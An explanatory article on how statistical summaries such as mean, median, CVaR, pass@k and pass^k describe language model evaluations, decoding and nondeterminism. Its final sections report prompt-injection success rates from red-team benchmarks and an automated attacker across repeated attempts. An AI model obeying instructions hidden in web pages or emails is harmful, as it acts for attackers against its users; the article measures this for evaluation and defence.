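# Mode, median, mean and worst case in language model evaluation and reward modelling

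## What do the mode, median and mean of a model's behaviour describe?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can produce many different replies to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user types), some far more probable than others. People who test these models usually reduce this variety to one number, such as the percentage of correct answers, an average grade, or the result of the best attempt. Developers do the same in reward modelling, where they train a second model on human comparisons to score each reply, then use the scores to train the first model or to choose among its replies. Statistics has several ways to reduce a varying quantity to one number. They measure different things and can give very different results for the same model.

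### From probabilities to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for": their example model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes fresh probabilities for the token after that. Following "all", the word "the" has .77, so the continuation "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the general rule for a whole reply of T tokens:

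P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

A high probability here means the text is typical of the language the model learned from. Aboulalaâ points out that such text can still be false.

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it would write "all the" every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "your" would come up after "thanks for" about 15 times in 100. A setting called temperature usually adjusts the probabilities first. The program raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 44% to 58% and "that" falls from 8% to 2%. At a temperature of 2, the four words' probabilities move closer together, to about 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into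 greedy decoding, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Two more settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p. With p at 0.9, "that" could never appear in the example. Decoding settings don't alter what the model has learned, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes of temperature, but they do change the outputs users get. The output distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible outputs for one prompt, therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings, and a result measured at one temperature may not hold at another. Even at temperature 0, outputs can vary a little in practice. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe in which "eggs"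 has probability .500 and "butter" .499. A rounding difference in the hardware can reverse their order, and everything after that word may change.

Texts have no natural average. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and found that they cared about the average output, the spread and the outliers but had no shared way to measure any of these for prose. One wondered whether stories with many different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Grading avoids this problem by giving each output a score. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model. Each prompt then has a distribution of scores, and ordinary statistics apply to it, though they describe only what the grader measures.

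### One prompt with four outcomes

Suppose that a model's outputs for one prompt have these scores:

| Score | Probability | Probability of this score or lower |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 6 | 30% | 55% |
| 9 | 45% | 100% |

A 9 is an excellent answer, and the −200 might be a command that wipes a customer's files.

The mode, the single most probable outcome, is 9, although 55% of draws score less. The mode also depends on what counts as an outcome. Thousands of different wordings, each with a tiny probability, may score 9, while one stock reply worth 5 is more probable than any other text. The most probable text then earns a 5 even though the most probable score is 9. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) classes it as an approximation because it chooses each token without accounting for what could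 follow. If "the" after "all" had a probability of .70 instead of .77, greedy decoding would still write "all the", with probability .31, although some continuation starting with "the" could have a probability as high as .33.

The median is 6, because the running total in the last column passes one half there. It would still be 6 if the worst score were −2,000, so it is a stable measure of ordinary use but does not reflect disasters. Means and medians can also differ in less extreme cases. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) concerns cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when a model gave low probability to the token that came next. During common kinds of training, the mean penalty alone can be a poor indicator of a model's quality, and the paper recommends reporting several percentiles beside it.

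The mean weights every score by its probability:

0.45 × 9 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.01 × (−200) = 5.05

No output scores the mean of 5.05, and three in four draws score higher. The one-in-a-hundred outcome lowers the mean by two points. If that outcome scored −2,000, the mean would be −12.95. This sensitivity is right for totals, since a million draws add up to roughly 5.05 million points. But adding the scores assumes that enough good answers can make up for a wiped disk, and somebody has to make that judgement about harm before calculating the mean.

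The mean is a less reliable guide to the usual case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends the mean for a model's "typical behavior" and the maximum for its most concerning output. On a scale from 0 to 100, one output in a hundred can move the mean by at most a point, but on the open-ended scale of the example it can move the mean much further. A lower limit on the scale can also hide how bad a failure is. If the grader's marks stopped at 0, the mean would be 7.05 and the wiped disk would count as one poor answer among many.

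A mean that depends heavily on a rare outcome is also hard to measure. An evaluator who takes 100 draws has a 37% chance of seeing no −200. The average will then be about 7.1, which is two points too high, and the evaluator could not tell this from the draws. There is also a 37% chance of seeing exactly one −200, which gives an average of about 5, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives 3 or lower.

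In ten draws, the chance of at least one 9 is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%, so anyone who can recognise and keep only the best output will almost always end up with a 9. The chance of at least one −200 in the same ten draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and it rises to 63% in a hundred draws. A best or worst score therefore means little without the number of draws, which STREAM also calls for reporting.

### Quantiles and CVaR

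The median is a quantile. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define the lower α-quantile as the smallest value x for which the probability of x or less is at least α. The median is the quantile with α at 50%. With α at 5%, the quantile is a score of 5, because only 1% of cases score −200, while 25% score 5 or less.

So a safety team that tracked the 5% quantile would see a score of 5, and would still see 5 if the worst score fell to minus two million. A quantile marks where the tail (the rare outcomes at one end of a distribution) begins, but doesn't measure how bad the tail gets. A quantile can also jump from one value to another. At exactly 1%, the lower quantile is −200, but the value becomes 5 if the definition requires "more than" 1% instead of "at least" 1%.

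Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. It comes from finance, where Acerbi and Tasche's name for it is expected shortfall. (Finance papers flip the sign so that losses are positive; here CVaR stays on the same scale as the scores.) If q is the α-quantile, their definition amounts to

CVaR = [ Σ (score × probability, over scores ≤ q) + q × (α − P(score ≤ q)) ] / α

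The worst 1% of cases in the example all score −200, so the worst-1% CVaR is −200. The worst 5% contain all of the −200s but only some of the 5s, so the sum over scores of 5 or less, −2 + 1.2 = −0.8, needs a correction of 5 × (0.05 − 0.25) = −1. Dividing the resulting −1.8 by 0.05 gives a worst-5% CVaR of −36. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against skipping this correction. Averaging every score at or below the 5% quantile would cover a quarter of all cases and give −3.2, which makes the tail look less than a tenth as bad as it is.

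Sarykalin and colleagues note that estimates of quantiles are more stable than estimates of CVaR, whose accuracy is limited by how accurately the tail is estimated. Here, the evaluator whose 100 draws happened to contain no −200 would estimate the worst-1% CVaR as 5.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

All of this concerned a single prompt. A benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test prompts, adds a second source of variation, since some prompts are harder than others: Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

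total variance = variance of the prompts' mean scores + average variance of the scores within a prompt

Wang's names for the two parts are data variance and prediction variance.

A benchmark of 100 prompts, each with the four-outcome distribution above, has an expected average of 5.05. Suppose that on a second benchmark of 100 prompts the model is perfectly predictable, so that 45 prompts always score 9, 30 always score 6, 24 always score 5, and one always scores −200. The average is again 5.05 and the total variance is also the same, about 428, but all of the variance is within prompts in the first benchmark and between prompts in the second. The average and total variance are therefore not enough to tell the two benchmarks apart.

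The difference matters to anyone who has to fix the model. On the predictable benchmark, they can find the one bad prompt and fix the model's response to it, and users who never send that prompt are safe. On the other benchmark, every prompt has a 1% chance of a disastrous response, so fixing the response to any one prompt would leave the rest of the risk in place. Sampling a second response to each prompt begins to distinguish the two cases, because on the predictable benchmark the −200 recurs on the same prompt.

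The average is even less informative with pass-or-fail grading. If a fraction p of all answers pass, the total variance is p(1 − p), whatever its source. A model can score 50% on a benchmark by having an even chance on every question, or by always solving half of the questions and never solving the rest.

Whether a model's results vary more between draws or between questions has to be measured. Wang compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the gap between two models usually varies more from draw to draw than from question to question. Temperature can change which is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between questions was larger at temperature 0.2 and variation between draws was larger at 0.8, while the total was similar. Wang's data cover only correctness, so the pattern may not hold for harmful outputs.

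With N prompts and K independent draws on each, the variance of the benchmark average is (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / N. Extra draws shrink only the within-prompt term, so if the aim is to predict performance on new prompts, they cannot remove the error that comes from having too few prompts.

### Which summary for which decision

Safety tests have mostly explored the variation between prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observe that testers search widely for prompts that bring out harmful replies, and then draw only one or a few outputs for each. At the scale of deployment the other kind of variation adds up. By their arithmetic, a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce about one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least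 one on a given day is 63%. Their footnote treats the two figures as nearly equal, which holds only when the expected number is well below one.)

Two more summaries are used for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency.

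| What someone needs to know | Summary that fits | In the four-outcome example |
|---|---|---|
| What one user will probably see | Mode and median of the scores | 9 is the likeliest score; the median is 6 |
| Total benefit over many users | Mean, times the number of uses | 5.05 points per use |
| Whether a capability exists at all | Best of many draws, or pass@k | At least one 9 in ten draws: 99.7% |
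| Whether an agent can run unattended | pass^k over the length of the job | A hundred draws with no −200: 37% |
| Whether a severe harm will occur at scale | Per-prompt harm probability and number of outputs, with CVaR for severity | About 10,000 outputs at −200 in a million draws; worst-1% CVaR −200 |

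## Does one greedy answer show what users will get?

Many evaluations run a model once per prompt at temperature 0 and report the result as the model's answer. Chat products usually sample, so their users get draws from the output distribution. How well the greedy answer represents those draws depends on the task, the model, and what "the model's answer" means, since the phrase can refer to three things that can differ.

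### Greedy output, most probable output and majority answer

Suppose a reply starts with token A (60%) or token B (40%). A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one, so the three complete outputs have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Greedy decoding picks A, the more likely first token, and ends with a 30% output, although the mode is the 40% output that starts with B. In their formulas, Joshi and colleagues write greedy decoding as if it returned the most probable whole output, which is wrong even in this small example.

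The most common final answer can differ from the answer in the most probable text or from the greedy answer. Suppose the prompt is a sum, both outputs starting with A reach 12 through different working, and the output starting with B reaches 15. The most probable text gives 15, but 60% of samples give 12. If one of the two A outputs gave 15 instead, 70% of samples would give 15, and greedy decoding could still return 12.

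Majority voting looks for this most common answer by sampling several solutions, extracting the final answer from each and keeping the one that occurs most often. It estimates the mode over answers, pooling all the texts that lead to the same answer. Joshi and colleagues calculate that if each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. With two possible answers and a probability of 0.4, the same formula gives 27%. Voting returns the model's most common answer more often than a single sample does, whether or not that answer is correct. It also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work directly on essays.

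When a reply is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, greedy decoding picks the most probable reply, and a majority vote over enough samples gives the same answer.

With longer texts, the mode can be useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation system's most probable output for every sentence of an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty. Good translations split their probability among many wordings, so an empty one with a probability of 1% can still be the mode. Greedy decoding would normally avoid the empty output, because the end-of-text marker is seldom the most probable first token.

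In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed the search for the mode more than the translation models. Samples from the models reproduced many statistics of real translations well, but the most probable translation had so little probability that it was almost arbitrary. In *MAP's Not Dead Yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) later found degenerate modes in versions of LLaMA-7B, a general language model. The most probable text of a given length was more fluent and on topic than the overall mode. So the mode of a long text is a poor guide to what a model usually writes, and a good greedy output does not show that the mode is good.

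### Greedy scores and sampled scores

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and several smaller open models, drawing 16 to 128 samples per question at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. Some of their results:

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo: greedy / sampled average | Llama-3-8B: greedy / sampled average | Qwen2-7B: greedy / sampled average |
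|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (simpler open requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling on most tasks, and the gap was by far the largest on code. Someone who sampled from Llama-3-8B at temperature 1 would get a working program about half as often as its greedy score suggests. One plausible reason is that errors accumulate. If each token of a 200-token program had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, only 82% of programs would be free of them. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it avoids errors that come from sampling an improbable one, though the most probable token can also be wrong.

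On AlpacaEval 2, sampling beat greedy decoding for every model except Mistral-7B. Song and colleagues suggest that its requests are easier and more often for information than for code. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two methods' scores were mostly within three points of each other. Llama-3-8B scored higher with sampling (50.7 against 47.8). It is unclear which method was better for Qwen2-7B, because the paper gives its greedy score as 64.4 in one table and 61.0 in another, with a sampled average of 61.7 in both.

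The decoding method can also change which model looks better. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.2 points under greedy decoding but trails it by 2.3 under sampling. The greedy lead is too small to mean much, but a leaderboard based on greedy decoding would still rank Qwen2-7B higher.

These gaps were measured at temperature 1 on models from 2024. They should shrink at lower temperatures. At temperature 1.5, Llama-3-8B struggled to solve any maths or coding problems but still did fairly well on open requests. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, had small gaps on maths and a moderate one on code, so the largest gaps may not appear in today's much stronger models.

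A greedy result can be more misleading on a single question than when averaged over many. In one GSM8K problem, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't accept a cost above $10 per class attended, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy solution gave 4, but it got there by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the $10 limit and treating the result as a number of classes. A greedy test would count this question as solved, although 89% of 128 sampled solutions were wrong.

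Sampling can also make a model look much stronger. When Song and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of Llama-3-8B's samples was right, the model beat GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and it proves little on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would hit the right one at least once in 16 draws 99% of the time. A more useful result came from GSM8K, where a reward model chose among eight samples without access to the correct answers. Its choices also beat GPT-4-Turbo, though they fell well short of perfect selection.

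### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

The rounding differences that make greedy output vary arise in long sums, because computers round at each step and the result depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Inside a language model the differences are tiny, and they change greedy output only where two tokens are nearly tied, as "eggs" and "butter" were in the recipe example.

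*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested greedy decoding on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model ran on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which the abstract reports as "up to 9% variation". The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

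The texts changed far more than the scores. On MATH500, 99.6% of this model's solutions differed somewhere between set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 5.8% differed, and accuracy on AIME did not vary. Reasoning models were affected most, because they write long solutions in which the two most likely next tokens often have similar probabilities. In one example, "know" was about 6 percentage points more likely than "have" on one set-up and 0.01 points less likely on another.

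Users of commercial services cannot choose the hardware. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs on some tasks. This is a range, so it is not directly comparable with Yuan's standard deviation. If accuracy followed a bell curve, a range of 15 points over ten runs would imply a standard deviation of about 5, but the scores that Atil and colleagues examined most closely did not follow one.

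Their abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70%, which is between two imaginary runs built from the ten actual ones. The best gets a question right if any actual run did, and the worst gets it wrong if any actual run did. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these composites scored 75% and 3%. The median score of the actual runs was 31.5%, and none came near either extreme.

Here too, the answers varied less than their wording. Over ten runs of a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o never gave ten identical texts for any question, but it chose the same option every time on 95% of questions. This variation would have little effect on software that reads only the chosen option, but software that depends on the exact wording could fail.

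The problem persists in newer models, but some are affected much more than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports exact-match rates at temperature 0 of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, over ten repeats of each prompt.

Researchers disagree about the immediate cause. Yuan and colleagues describe parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for text generation. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results each time. They say the order of the additions depends on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. Yuan's measurements also fit this account, since batch size was one of the things that changed between set-ups.

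Rounding errors still affect sampled answers, but averaging over many samples makes their effect on a benchmark score small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they have a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. This is because, in the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, a small change d in one token's score moves its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 25 times larger at 0.5 than at 0.99. When Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 sampled runs and 0.4 when they averaged 64. They recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

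Repeating a greedy run many times doesn't show how much sampled replies will vary. If a model gives one token a probability of 51% and another 49%, and rounding errors never change which ranks first, a thousand greedy runs will all return the first token. Sampling at temperature 1 would return the second in about half of the replies.

### Models without a temperature setting

Some models do not offer greedy decoding. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so it reports three runs of the same task. The success rate was close to 96% each time, so one run would have given nearly the same overall figure for this task. The number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of the 43 requirements.

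GPT-5 is more than a year old, and models differ in which temperature settings they accept. The Claude models in *The Great Pretender*, for example, accepted a temperature of 0. An evaluator therefore has to check the documentation for the exact model and version. If the temperature can't be set, a single run is one draw from a distribution that depends partly on the provider's settings, and only repeated runs show how much the draws vary.

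Comparisons with older results also become unreliable. If a laboratory tested last year's model greedily but can only sample from this year's, part of any difference in score comes from the decoding method. For Qwen2-7B on HumanEval, the decoding method alone made a difference of 19.5 points.

### Should engineers remove the variation?

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at temperature 0 as a fault to repair. Its engineers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.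 The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The post also argues that exact repeatability helps reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and learns from their rewards. If the program that generates the attempts rounds numbers differently from the program that trains the model, the training data comes from a slightly different model. In the laboratory's experiment, with the mismatch uncorrected, the reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs match bit for bit prevented the collapse, and so did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

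Joshi and colleagues replied with a paper whose title claims that "deterministic inference kills". They want evaluators to measure variation, and they propose two goals besides identical output: a stable distribution of outputs across machines, and stable meaning when the wording changes. They accept that exact repeatability helps with debugging, regression tests and reinforcement learning. Their stronger claim is that greedy decoding hides abilities that sampling reveals.

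Most of their comparisons cannot establish this, because they compare a single greedy answer with a majority vote or a selection from many samples, which changes both randomness and selection at once. In a test of summarising news articles to specification, LLaMA-3's success rate rose from 48% with greedy decoding to 64% with the best of eight samples. But the program chose the best sample using the same scores that defined success, and one of those scores compared the summary with a human-written reference, which ordinary users don't have. The paper describes a condition with one random sample, which would have separated the effect of randomness from that of selection, but omits it from the table of results.

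The classification results are harder to accept. The paper reports that when models labelled short reviews and comments for sentiment or sarcasm, a vote over 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 points for most models. The prompts followed the usual pattern of a short text and then its label. If a model answers with only the label, and each label starts with a different token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable label and a vote should converge on the same one. Gains this large would require the models to write something before the label or express one label in several ways, and the paper does not show that they did. In the text, LLaMA-3 8B also rises from about 55% to about 75% on sentiment, but the plot for that model and task shows a gain of about 6 points. The caption of the main accuracy plot still contains the word "Placeholder".

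The claim is more plausible for reasoning problems, since different chains of steps can lead to the same answer and a vote can pool them. For these problems, the paper counts "collapsed failures", in which the greedy solution is wrong but at least one sampled solution is right, and calls their share of greedy failures substantial. But on StrategyQA, one of its three reasoning benchmarks, every answer is yes or no. A model that guessed at random and wrote a matching justification would be right at least once in eight samples 99.6% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of hidden ability on that benchmark.

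Song and colleagues compared a greedy answer with the average single sample, and the greedy answer was better on most tasks. This suggests that the gains from drawing many samples come mainly from the voting or selection that follows. It also means that greedy tests on maths and code usually overstated how well a single sampled reply would do. For harmful outputs, a greedy test can instead understate the problem, because it can miss a harmful reply that sampling occasionally produces.

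The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the computed probabilities repeatable, but an evaluator can still sample from them as often as needed, as the lab did in its own reinforcement learning experiment. Once the rounding noise is removed, any remaining variation between samples comes from the model's output distribution, which is what Joshi and colleagues want to measure.

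## What do pass@1, pass@k and pass^k each tell a decision-maker?

Evaluators who run a model several times on each task can report pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds), pass@k (at least one of k) or pass^k (all k), each averaged over tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the values for that task are

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

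An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%. Pass@5 matters to someone who needs one good result from five tries, and pass^5 matters to someone who needs all five to be good.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. Substituting c/n for p in the formula gives a pass@k estimate that is too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and an evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0%. Exactly one succeeds half of the time, and the estimate is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Both succeed the remaining quarter of the time, and the estimate is 100%. These estimates average 62.5%.

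Chen and colleagues removed the bias in their 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Their estimator, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Beyond Pass@k*, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To see where it comes from, imagine picking k of the n recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of groups without a success. Every group is itself a set of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The share of all-failure groups therefore has the right value on average, whatever p is.

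Suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeed and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The simpler method, which uses the observed failure rate directly, gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. By the same reasoning, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. For these ten attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%.

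An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be noisy. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem. They counted how many attempts each measure needed before its ranking settled into the final one, which was based on average accuracy. Average accuracy needed about 44 attempts on one set and 27 on another, while pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 needed about 70 and 49. On the other two sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle at all. The paper recommends replacing pass@k with an estimate that ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. But basing the final ranking on average accuracy put pass@k at a disadvantage, because a model that occasionally solves many different problems can rightly rank higher on pass@8 than on average accuracy. The experiment is therefore a better argument for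 taking many attempts than for dropping pass@k where someone needs to know it.

The estimator also requires each of the n attempts to be a separate try at the whole task. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluations that run an agent once and enter the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as n and the number of tests passed as c. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. With simulated agents, this mistake gave scores of 96% to 98%, when the correct scores were 0% to 12%. The simulation doesn't show how common the mistake is in published benchmarks. In a small trial on real software repairs, an agent's patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but the agent fully solved only one of the five tasks.

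Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure "reliability@k", an unfortunate name because it still measures the chance of at least one success in k tries. In their experiments, which use eight attempts and k = 5, an agent that fails four of its eight attempts at a task still scores 100% on that task, because any five of the attempts include at least one success.

### Two models with the same average

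Two models can both score 50% on a benchmark if Model A has an even chance of solving each task and Model B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |

You can't compute pass@10 or pass^10 from a benchmark's average pass@1 alone. If pass@1 is 50%, pass@10 can be anywhere from 50% to 99.9%, and pass^10 can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Putting the average into the single-task formulas gives Model A's values, which are the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k for that average. They are correct only if the model has the same chance of solving every task.

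If a model solves a task with probability p, then over two independent attempts its pass@2 is 2p − p² and its pass^2 is p², so the two always add up to twice pass@1. Model A has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%, while Model B has 50% on both, so both models have a pass@1 of 50%. The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 shows how much of a model's failure comes from chance and how much from tasks it can't do.

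Someone who can recognise a correct result would choose Model A, which solves nearly every task within ten tries. Model B is better for unsupervised work, provided that its owner can find out in advance which half of the tasks it solves. If the tasks are instead attacks, and success means that the attacker gets through, almost every attack would succeed against Model A within ten tries, compared with half of them against Model B.

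### Attackers who can try again

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act for an attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the test report released with the model, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measured how often attacks had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The card plots the results in two charts, one for hidden instructions alone and one that adds direct attacks by the user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

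If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The reported rates are lower because some targets are much harder to break than others. They fit well with a simple mixture in which 37% of targets can never be broken and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. This would give rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Other mixtures would fit too, but would give different rates for a thousand attempts. In this mixture the rate would stay at 63%, but it would keep rising if the resistant targets had a small chance of being broken.

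Gray Swan collected attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. The rates therefore seem to describe an attacker whose attempts are different proven attacks, and they are weak evidence about an attacker who sends one message repeatedly.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, because Claude models were at or near the maximum score on the old one. The rates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are therefore not comparable with each other, but each can be compared with what equal chances would give:

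| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If all attempts had equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Because of rounding, the equal-chances figure for Opus 5 could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%, so the reported 2.0% is only a little below it. At such low rates, fifteen attempts are too few to show whether the risk is spread evenly. The comparison between companies also changes with k. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt and 10 times as vulnerable over fifteen attempts. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, but tested the other companies'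 models through public services that may have had some.

The Opus 5 card also contains a real counterpart to Models A and B. In these tests, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts on each scenario. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when Opus 5 was writing code and 0.54% when Opus 5 was operating a computer through its screen (both with extended reasoning on). The rates are almost the same, but the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while all of the computer-use successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one of 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

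The two ways of counting can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material, the share of coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be due to chance, but whether the safeguard appears to have helped slightly or made things worse depends on which measure a reader sees.

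Shade's attempts are not independent draws, because it is built to learn from what works. It had also practised on the same coding scenarios against earlier models, and those tries do not count towards the 200. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact set-up and risk detection with each attempt. But Anthropic also points out in its card that one hidden instruction on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page. The attacker then gets one try per agent without further effort.

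### Choosing the measure and the number of attempts

A dangerous-capability test is meant to show whether a model can do something harmful at all. Failed attempts do little to hinder a patient misuser who can recognise a success, so pass@k with a large k is a suitable measure. If the grader gives marks instead of pass or fail, the equivalent is the best score in a stated number of runs, which STREAM recommends for a model's most concerning output.

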